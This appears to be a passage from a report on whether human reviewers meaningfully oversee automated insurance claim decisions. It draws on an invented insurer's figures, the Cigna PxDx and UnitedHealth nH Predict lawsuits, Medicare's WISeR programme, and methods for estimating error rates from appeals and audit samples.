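| Reviewers have the right intentions | An adjuster whose bonus depends on low claims costs lets low settlements pass |

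The EDPS also recommends explanations as a remedy, but the evidence it cites is mixed. In one study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. In another, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation simple. The results may differ because some explanations help the reader check the recommendation and others don't. If the explanation is "dark marks in photograph 3", the adjuster can check the photograph, whereas "signs of long-term moisture" sounds convincing but doesn't identify any evidence to check.

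The EDPS checklist says that a system that needs frequent intervention is not ready for use, but it doesn't define "frequent". The invented insurer's reviewers change 104 decisions a month, which is 13% of the files they see but only 1% of all claims. A better test would be what happens to customers when a reviewer misses an error.

### When agreeing is easier than disagreeing

Some insurers may meet every condition on paper and then undermine them with another rule, such as requiring a supervisor's approval for each override. That rule can stop a careless or dishonest payment, but it makes disagreeing with the software slower and more visible than agreeing. Between 2014 and 2019, employment advisers in Poland could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny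 from above. An insurer can keep the protection by basing approval on the stakes, for instance by having a supervisor sign every decision on a claim above $25,000, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the software.

Productivity targets can discourage overrides without anyone telling the reviewer to agree with the software. Suppose she must finish 40 flagged files in a seven-hour day. Confirming the software's decision takes 8 minutes, and overturning it takes 35 because she has to gather evidence and write a reason. If she confirmed all 40, she would have 100 minutes to spare, which is enough time to overturn three of them instead. At the invented insurer, about six of the 40 decisions would be wrong, so she couldn't correct them all and meet the target.

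In Robodebt, an Australian system that issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Staff targets at naviHealth and review times at Cigna raise the same issue in American health insurance. A workload cap is safer than a minimum because it limits how many files a manager can assign and doesn't reward speed. The EDPS lists how often reviewers override decisions among possible indicators, but making this a personal target would push reviewers to confirm wrong decisions or overturn sound ones.

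Removing penalties may not be enough. The TechDispatch describes a European Commission study in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. An adjuster may therefore protect her employer's money without being told to, so an insurer that wants her to consider the customer's loss has to say so.

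The value of a second reviewer depends largely on whether she sees her colleague's opinion before forming her own. Seeing it lets her examine the reasoning and creates a clear chain of responsibility, but she may also simply agree with it. Of the 120 errors among the insurer's flagged files, one reviewer misses 36. A second reviewer who judges independently and also misses 30% would leave about 11 of those 36 uncorrected. If seeing the first opinion led her to accept 80% of the wrongly confirmed decisions, about 29 would remain. These figures assume that the insurer settles every disagreement correctly, and assuming independence is optimistic because difficult files are difficult for both reviewers.

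Reviewing every flagged file twice would also double the 200 hours of work. The EDPS checklist reserves independent double review for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, and calls for a documented way to break ties. Denials of large claims or urgent treatment would be natural candidates.

The invented insurer should check a sample of both overrides and confirmations, even though confirmations are duller to check. Of its 104 overrides, 20 are wrong, while a random 104 of its 696 confirmations would contain only about five mistakes. Checking only overrides would therefore find more errors per case, but it would miss all 36 errors that reviewers confirmed. It would also teach reviewers that they can avoid inspection by agreeing with the software. The insurer should also ask for a short reason when a reviewer confirms a decision. At one minute each, 696 reasons take less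 than 12 hours a month.

### Feeding overrides back into the model

An insurer can use overrides to retrain its model by adding the reviewed cases to the training data, with the reviewer's decision as the correct answer. Shahid and colleagues warn against automatically treating overrides as correct, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased, rushed or bound by local practice.

At the invented insurer, reviewers' final decisions are wrong on 56 of the 800 flagged files, or 7%, compared with 15% for the software alone. Training the software on all 800 final decisions would therefore give it more accurate examples than its own decisions. Training it only on the overrides would be riskier, since 20 of the 104, or 19%, are mistakes. If reviewers wrongly overturned 10% of sound decisions instead of 3%, 68 of 152 overrides, or nearly half, would be wrong.

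Retraining helps most when reviewers keep correcting the same error and the model's inputs contain the information needed to avoid it. If adjusters repeatedly raise low estimates for cars with new headlamps, the model can learn to price the headlamps. In the kitchen claim, however, the adjuster relied on meter readings that the model never received. If the insurer retrains the model on the photographs and invoice with the answer "pay", it may learn to disregard dark marks and start paying for genuine slow leaks. It would be better to have the software prompt for meter readings whenever the timing of a leak is in dispute, and to fix the rule that applied the wear exclusion too broadly.

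Shared habits are harder to spot than individual mistakes. Suppose most adjusters cut builders' estimates by 10% without checking them, and the model learns to make the same cut. Its figures would seem right to reviewers, who would stop overriding them, and the drop in overrides would look like progress.

Confirmations cause a similar loop. When a reviewer accepts a wrong denial because the software proposed it, the review adds no independent evidence, but the training data then record the denial as confirmed by a person. The 36 errors that reviewers missed would return to the model this way. To limit this, the insurer can give more weight to cases with outside evidence, such as a final repair bill, and to cases that reviewers judged before seeing the software's output. It also needs to include some unflagged claims, as in fraud detection.

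A retrained model should first run alongside the old one without affecting customers, which CHAP calls shadow mode. Reviewers should then check every output for a trial period. They also need updated training. According to the EDPS checklist, a change in the system can make their earlier training obsolete, since a reviewer who has learned to distrust one kind of estimate may keep correcting it after the fault is gone. Such feedback between model and reviewers appears to be uncommon, as Nirujan and colleagues found that proposed tools rarely connect live monitoring with the model's history and human accountability.

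### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS discusses, pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers couldn't automate, and with supervising a machine that replaced them because it did the job better. Claims work has a further difficulty because adjusters used to learn on the simple claims that software now settles. A recruit who starts with flagged files handles disputed leaks before she has seen fifty ordinary ones, and an experienced colleague gradually forgets what an ordinary claim looks like.

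The evidence for this loss of skill comes mainly from fields such as aviation. When Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, partly because they had too little training in flying manually under such conditions. An adjuster has days rather than minutes to decide, so lost skill would probably show up as slower work and a growing reliance on the software's answer.

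Insurers can slow the loss of skill by having reviewers decide some ordinary claims from start to finish. Adding one such claim for every ten flagged ones would mean 80 extra files a month, which would take 20 hours. The EDPS checklist also recommends testing people periodically without the system. Such a test shows whether an adjuster can still judge a leak herself, though she may try harder on a test than in her daily work.

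Another method comes from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. An insurer could similarly add invented claims with known errors to the queue, giving reviewers the quick feedback that real claims rarely provide. The invented claims must be realistic enough that staff don't learn to recognize them, and the insurer has to remove them before they reach the payment system. Reviewing them also takes time away from real customers, so a few a week is probably enough.

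These skills matter most when someone stops the system. Reviewing all 10,000 monthly claims would take 2,500 hours, and the invented insurer's two reviewers have 240. Unless the insurer has planned for a stoppage, for example by paying small claims under fixed rules and borrowing adjusters for the rest, its managers will be under strong pressure to switch a faulty system back on.

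## Health insurance cases in which the human review was disputed

In three American disputes, an insurer or a government agency says that clinicians decide every denial, while patients or campaigners say that software effectively does. Two are class actions against the insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth. The third concerns WISeR, a Medicare programme that pays technology companies to review requests for treatment.

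Many of the best-known details of these disputes are still allegations, and neither class action has reached trial. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the complaint is true and asks whether the plaintiffs would then have a case, so a decision to let the lawsuit continue is not a finding that the alleged events took place.

### Cigna's PxDx

The name "PxDx" combines the usual medical abbreviations for procedure and diagnosis. A doctor who bills an insurer sends codes for the treatment and for the patient's condition. According to the plaintiffs, PxDx flags treatments that do not match preset criteria, and a Cigna physician then signs the denials. The patient has already had the treatment, so she may have to pay for it herself.

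Cigna's policies state that a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegation that physicians instead rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files.

The most quoted figure comes from the investigative news organization ProPublica. Citing documents, it reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the over 300,000 requests for payment they denied in two months of 2022, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

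A physician could average 1.2 seconds per claim by signing a batch of 1,000 denials after looking at the list for 20 minutes, or by spending two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the other 99. Either way, the physician could not have read most of the patients' records. But the average does not show how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the plaintiffs in the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated federal benefits law.

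Quick decisions of this kind can be justified when a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, because a physician who reads the whole record will reach the same answer as one who reads two codes. But the codes aren't enough when coverage depends on something they leave out. For example, Cigna's policy on one type of pelvic ultrasound covers screening for women with an increased risk of ovarian or endometrial cancer, and a patient's risk might appear only in her doctor's notes, in a mention of her mother's illness.

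The court ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in March 2025. Cigna had argued that even on the plaintiffs' account, doctors used the system, so the company had kept its promise that a medical director would decide. The judge disagreed, holding that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even if Cigna has wide discretion to interpret the plan. He ruled on what the promise means, and the plaintiffs must still prove that Cigna's physicians did no more than push a button.

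The judge settled one question of fact in Cigna's favour, finding that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. The three plaintiffs had no such letters and offered no evidence to the contrary.

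A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did receive a letter that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article. Patients evidently found it hard to tell which process had handled their claims, so it is difficult for outsiders to gather examples of bad reviews, even if there are many.

The judge also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. He let the plaintiffs whose insurance claims had gone through PxDx proceed with their claim that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plan. He also let part of a claim under California's unfair competition law proceed. The plaintiffs want the court to stop Cigna from denying claims through PxDx, which would affect future reviews as well as their own cases.

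By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs. Lawyers for both sides reported in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Cigna's witnesses are giving evidence once for both this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar class action in Connecticut. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, which would let them represent other patients. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

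### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where they receive daily nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth began reviewing these stays for the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need after discharge. The software draws on a database of about six million patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter critical of insurers.

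The company gives its own description of the process in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, receives the prediction and uses it to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home.
2. The coordinator also uses it to help choose the date of the next coverage review, although the date remains a matter for her clinical judgment.
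3. On that date she collects the facility's records. She can approve more days but cannot deny them.
4. If she is unsure that the stay is still medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who examines the patient's clinical information and decides.

UnitedHealth says that only medical directors issue denials and that they do not rely on nH Predict to do so. It employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors for this work, and new directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

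Even if this description is accurate, the prediction could affect who loses cover. Suppose two patients each need 20 days in a facility, and the software predicts 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinator schedules their reviews for those days, a physician may review the first patient's case on day 14, while the second patient goes home before anyone reviews her stay. The physician could wrongly end the first patient's cover without ever having seen the prediction. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare's payment rules also require periodic assessments, so some reviews would take place without the software.

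The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict in practice replaced the physicians. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint's "90% error rate" is based only on denials that patients appealed.

HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter, describes internal company documents that set a 2023 goal for staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Staff who missed the goal reportedly risked discipline. The newsletter credits STAT, a health news outlet, with first exposing the algorithm in November 2023.

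A margin of 1% leaves very little room for clinical judgment. If it applies to each patient, a stay can differ from a 17-day prediction by only about four hours. If it applies to a coordinator's whole caseload, a coordinator with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, has a margin of 8.5 days on a total of 850. One patient who stays ten extra days because of an infection would put her over that margin, unless others left early.

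Coordinators cannot deny care, so such a target would not by itself produce a denial, but it could lead a coordinator to refer borderline patients to a physician instead of approving more days. UnitedHealth's account of who signs the denials and the plaintiffs' account of what causes them could therefore both be partly true.

### What the Minnesota court has decided

In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the Lokken plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed two claims to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both concern UnitedHealth's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

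The court later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents. The case may therefore establish who or what made the decisions, but not how many patients needed more care. The case could proceed because those documents promised human review, which is relevant to any insurer whose policy documents make the same promise.

UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025. The parties kept arguing over documents, and on 9 March the judge in charge of pretrial matters issued the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted.

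| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility reviews | Policies, procedures and training since January 2017 | Material on facilities where naviHealth does not use the tool |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals, and whether its makers intended it to supplant physicians' decisions; who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
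| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-hospital claims, and on expected savings from those claims | The companies' general revenue, profit and value |
| Investigations | Government investigations of AI or of decisions on post-hospital care | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
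| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Notices ending cover | Names of the staff involved in notices to 300 patients, and of those who trained staff to use the tool | Names of the staff involved for every patient in the proposed class |

On incentives, UnitedHealth had offered documents about medical directors only, but the court found the coordinators' records directly relevant as well. Those records could show whether the 1% target existed as reported and whether anyone lost pay or a job over it.

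The plaintiffs' main question is about what people did with the predictions, so they can investigate it without the source code. They could compare the predicted date, the review date and the date coverage ended. If a patient's condition worsened after the prediction, the plaintiffs should be able to tell from the records whether anyone took that into account.

UnitedHealth had called the claim that nH Predict determines coverage a "faulty premise", and the judge's order left that argument for later.

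The order also cites an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is an official finding rather than an allegation, but it does not separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's reviewers. Both started on UnitedHealth's cases in July 2019, so stricter reviewers could have caused some or all of the increase.

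The case concerns health insurance, but *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, advises policyholders to seek similar evidence in other lines of insurance. If the homeowner with the flooded kitchen had sued, for example, he could have asked whether his insurer designed its software to replace the adjuster's judgment. A court in another case might refuse such a request, but an insurer should assume that outsiders may read its staff targets and the minutes of its oversight board.

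In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Georgetown Law's docket lists several later scheduling orders, the latest from 18 September 2026, so these dates may have changed. The docket shows no ruling on class certification.

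Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth and faces a class action with similar allegations. Georgetown Law lists the case, *Barrows v. Humana*, in the federal court for western Kentucky. If the allegations are true, they suggest a problem with how insurers used a shared vendor's tool, not only with UnitedHealth's management.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model brings software-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* notes that prior authorization is rare there. The model began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to services provided from 15 January, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. CMS plans to run it until the end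 of 2031.

Technology companies review requests for selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and nerve-stimulating implants. They use software to help assess whether the treatment is medically necessary. According to an article on Mondaq, CMS states that appropriately licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, using standardized, evidence-based procedures.

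The rule doesn't specify how long a clinician must spend on a case or how independent her judgment must be. Under the rule, she also works for or answers to a company with a financial interest in the result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, alleges that vendors can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied care.

The vendor also decides how many clinicians to hire and how many cases each one gets. Hiring too few would pressure them to agree with the software, just as a productivity target would.

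According to DLA Piper (2026), earlier Medicare audits paid through contingency fees led to denials and a large backlog of appeals, and WISeR could do the same if it creates similar incentives. Under WISeR, a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A surgeon who disagrees with a refusal must therefore either operate without knowing whether Medicare will pay or leave the refusal unchallenged.

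The published denial figures are difficult to interpret. EFF claims that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% typical of Medicare Advantage plans. But WISeR covers services that CMS selected because it suspected waste, so approval rates should be lower even if every review is careful. A fairer test would compare approval rates for the same services in Medicare Advantage, or have independent physicians reconsider a sample of denials.

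There is more direct evidence of delay, but only from one medical system. The office of Senator Cantwell of Washington state published data from the University of Washington's medical system dated 20 April 2026. Before WISeR, urgent approvals took one day and routine approvals took three. Under WISeR, both took 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural steroid injections for pain.

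Urgent and routine requests had equal waiting times, which suggests that urgent cases were not getting priority. The waiting times do not show whether the delay came from the software, a shortage of clinicians or incomplete paperwork.

EFF sued CMS on 25 March 2026 after the agency allegedly failed to answer EFF's January request for records on the WISeR programme. The lawsuit sought the records and did not ask the court to stop the programme. According to EFF, the lawsuit has since produced about 1,000 pages, including contracts, status reports and complaints from providers. The group says the records show "widespread delays and denials of care" and include reports of harm to patients.

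These are official records, but EFF wrote the summary. Complaints can show what went wrong for particular providers, but not how common a problem was without the total number of requests. A lawsuit over access to records also does not test whether clinicians exercised independent judgment. The sources on that question are CMS's description of the rule and its critics' opposing interpretation of early results.

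A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in December 2025 would prohibit WISeR and similar experiments in traditional Medicare.

### Warning signs visible from outside

People outside the insurer rarely see a reviewer at work, but the disputes suggest four signs that a review may have been recorded without really being done. Each sign also has a harmless explanation, so an investigator needs to know what evidence would show which explanation is right.

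| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews take seconds | The cases are duplicates or break a simple rule | Time spent on each case, and a log of the documents opened |
| Reviewers nearly always agree with the software | The software is nearly always right | A second review of a random sample by people who have not seen the software's answer |
| Staff have targets tied to the software's output | Managers use the predictions only for planning | Records of whether pay, ratings or discipline depended on the targets |
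| Reviewers do not have the full file | The codes or summary contain everything the policy asks about | Reasons that refer to facts in the customer's own record |

An outsider can often estimate review time from staffing figures. If ten physicians each have 120 hours a month for reviews and together sign 9,000 denials, they have at most eight minutes per denial, and less if they also review cases that they approve. Giving five minutes to each of Cigna's reported 300,000 denials would have required about 104 physicians working the same hours for two months.

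The average time per case can make a review look more thorough than it is. If nine cases in ten take two seconds and the tenth takes 20 minutes, the average is about two minutes. An auditor should ask for the median and for the share of cases completed in less time than it takes to open the record.

Agreement with the software is harder to judge because physicians should usually agree with a good system. Suppose physicians confirm 998 of 1,000 proposed denials. That would be the right result if the software had made only two mistakes and they had corrected both. But if independent physicians reviewed a random 100 of the confirmed denials and found six wrong, the full set would contain about 60 uncorrected mistakes, and probably more than 20 even after allowing for sampling error.

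When software predicts a patient's length of stay, an outsider can compare the predicted dates with the dates cover ended. A close match is suspicious because patients recover at different speeds, but it may also mean that staff used the prediction to arrange care at home in time. Cases in which the patient developed a new problem after the prediction would be more telling. If a patient caught pneumonia on day 10 and her cover still ended on the predicted day 14, the reviewer should be able to explain why the illness made no difference.

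Outsiders can look in contracts and performance reviews for incentives such as a limit on days or a share of savings, though they may need a court order or a records lawsuit to get these documents. A target matters more if it applies to the person who chooses which cases a physician sees, because the physician may never learn about patients who were handled differently.

A customer who wants to find out whether reviewers had the full file can start with the denial letter. According to Cigna, a PxDx letter lists the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. The reviewer may have seen nothing else, or may have read the record and then sent a standard text. A letter that explains why six weeks of physiotherapy did not meet the policy's requirement is better evidence that someone considered the patient's history. It is still not conclusive, because a language model can take that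 detail from the record and write the explanation without a physician reading the record or the explanation.

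## Measuring whether the oversight works

An outsider has to infer from letters and staffing figures whether anyone really reviewed a decision, but the insurer holds the files and can measure how many wrong decisions get past its software and its reviewers. The override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, is the easiest number to obtain, but it means little on its own.

### Reading an override rate

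Two insurers can have the same override rate even if their reviewers catch very different shares of the software's errors. Suppose reviewers at each insurer receive 800 flagged files and change 16 of them, or 2%. At the first insurer, the software got 16 files wrong and the reviewers corrected them all. At the second, the software got 120 wrong, and the reviewers corrected 14 of those, missed the other 106 and wrongly changed two correct decisions.

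A senior adjuster could re-decide the changed files to find out how many overrides were right. This check has limited value, because nearly all overrides will be right if reviewers change only glaring errors. The two insurers differ much more in the files that reviewers confirmed.

| | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Errors among confirmed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive reviewers | 16 of 800 (2%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 0 of 784 |
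| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 16 of 800 (2%) | 14 of 16 (88%) | 106 of 784 (14%) |
| The invented insurer | 104 of 800 (13%) | 84 of 104 (81%) | 36 of 696 (5%) |

The hypothetical insurer has the lowest share of correct overrides, but its reviewers remove a net 64 errors, compared with 12 at the second insurer. Judging reviewers only by how often their overrides are correct would therefore reward inattentive reviewers.

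The two rates are still useful together. If reviewers change many decisions and are usually right, the software probably has a fault. If they change many and are usually wrong, they distrust a sound system. If they change few and are usually right, the insurer has to check a sample of confirmed files before drawing any conclusion.

### What appeal figures leave open

Customers or their doctors start appeals, so appeals don't depend on which files the insurer chooses to check. But most people never appeal, which limits what appeal figures can show.

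Take 1,000 denials, of which patients appeal 120 (12%) and the insurer reverses 96 (80% of those). If every reversal was correct and every upheld denial was sound, 96 of the denials were wrong and 24 were right. Nobody has looked again at the other 880. If they were all right, 9.6% of the denials were wrong, and if they were all wrong, 97.6% were. In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share r of those appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between:

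a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − a, the share that nobody appealed. A high reversal rate does nothing to narrow it.

In the complaint against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but appealed only about 0.2% of denials, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. At those rates, patients would have appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won 180. The "90% error rate" therefore applies only to appealed denials, and the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

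A single estimate requires a guess about how often the unappealed denials were wrong compared with the appealed ones. In the example with 1,000 denials, about 17% of all denials would be wrong if the unappealed ones were wrong a tenth as often, and about 45% if they were wrong half as often. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which favours the lower estimate. But patients who are very ill or have no one to help them may not appeal even when their case is strong.

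Even the lower limit isn't entirely reliable, because a doctor may leave a test result out of the original request and send it with the appeal. The insurer then reverses a denial that was correct based on the file its reviewer had.

### The Medicare Advantage figures

The most complete figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses insurers' reports to CMS. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed, or roughly 380,000. The reversal rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 95.5% at Centene.

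The figures for 2025 are quite different. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. This doesn't establish that insurers became stricter, because the newer figures cover only the six largest insurers and are weighted by enrolment. UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate of the six and has the most members, but it received few requests per member in 2024. It therefore counts for more in the new average than it would if KFF could weight by requests.

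KFF could not do that because insurers are required to publish percentages but not counts. Cigna, for example, disclosed that in 2025 it denied 27% of standard requests in its individual and family plans and reversed 35% on appeal, but not how many appeals it received. Without counts, nobody can calculate the limits above. An insurer that reports reversing 0% on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require counts, though not a breakdown by type of treatment.

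The appeal process also affects the reversal rate. Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in managed Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* explains that a Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an outside reviewer. The federal health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) has suggested that this encourages plans to review appeals more carefully. If so, a high reversal rate may reflect good appeal reviews as well as bad first decisions.

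HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials for Skilled Nursing Facility Admission* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers. Together, these insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

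naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of all the requests, including some for other insurers. It denied 14%, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These are admission requests, whereas the lawsuit concerns when to end a stay, and the figures do not separate the software's influence from that of naviHealth's staff.

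| Denials | Appealed | Reversed | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The last row is troubling even at its lower limit. If every reversed denial was wrong from the start, at least one in six patients refused a nursing facility should have been admitted. Missing documents may explain some of the reversals, but a reversal rate of 19 in 20 needs a better explanation.

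Reversals were much less common for other care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports reversal rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where the rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. An insurer's overall reversal rate therefore depends on which treatments its members request. HHS OIG recommended that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, but CMS did not clearly accept or reject the recommendation.

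### Re-deciding a random sample

Estimating how many decisions are wrong requires deciding a random sample of cases again. HHS OIG did this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 of the prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 qualified for review. Experts in Medicare's rules read the files, and physicians read those that depended on medical necessity. An estimated 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

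Appeals data could not have produced that estimate. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so anywhere from about 6% to 99% of all denials could have been wrong. The audit also found that within three months insurers had reversed wrong denials amounting to only 3% of all denials, leaving roughly ten of every 13 wrongly denied requests still denied. Every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed was among those reversed, but most were not appealed.

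Reading the files also revealed why some requests were wrongly refused. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a restriction that Medicare's rule does not contain. In a separate sample of refused payments, 18% met the rules. One of these exposed a software fault that attached the wrong tax number to a provider, and the insurer said the same fault may have affected 163 other requests. A random sample has a fair chance of including an example of a repeated error like this, which outlier detection can easily miss.

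Two features of the review could make the 13% estimate too low. The reviewers could see the insurer's reasons, which they needed in order to check the rule it had cited, but this may have led them to accept some bad denials. A panel of three physicians also reconsidered cases in which the first physician found the treatment necessary or wanted advice, but not cases in which the first physician agreed with the denial.

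The insurers' association AHIP argued that unclear Medicare guidance was often the main reason for incorrect denials, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). HHS OIG could not tell whether CMS would have permitted some of the insurers' extra criteria. The 13% is therefore an estimate of how often insurers refused care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered, and some of those refusals may have been allowed.

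The invented insurer can draw a random sample of 300 from the 9,200 claims a month that its software doesn't flag. It removes the decision, the letter and the payment entry from each file, then has experienced adjusters decide the claims afresh. Suppose they find no errors. If 1% of the unflagged claims had been decided wrongly, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore put the 95% upper limit for the error rate near 1%, or about 92 of the 9,200 claims. For any sample without errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit.

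Stating the limit matters because people can easily read too much into a clean sample. This insurer has 80 errors among its unflagged claims, and a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. Reviewing the sample takes 75 hours at 15 minutes per file. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 clean files and 750 hours, so an insurer that wants more certainty should instead combine samples from several months, provided that it hasn't changed the software in between.

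A single sample also provides little information about denials. If 8% of unflagged claims are denials, a sample of 300 files will include about 24 of them, and finding no errors in those 24 puts the limit at about 12%. If the insurer instead sampled 150 denials and 150 payments separately and found no errors, the limit would be about 2% for each group. The insurer would then weight the two results by each group's share of unflagged claims to get an overall figure.

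The experts will also make mistakes. If they err on 3% of sound decisions, as the insurer's reviewers do, they will wrongly dispute about nine of the 300 files, while the sample will contain only two or three real errors. The insurer therefore has to settle disputed files with further evidence, such as the garage's final invoice, instead of counting every disagreement as an error. Experts can also miss the software's errors, so the insurer should check a few files on which the experts and the software agree in the same way.

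### Planted errors and paired reviewers

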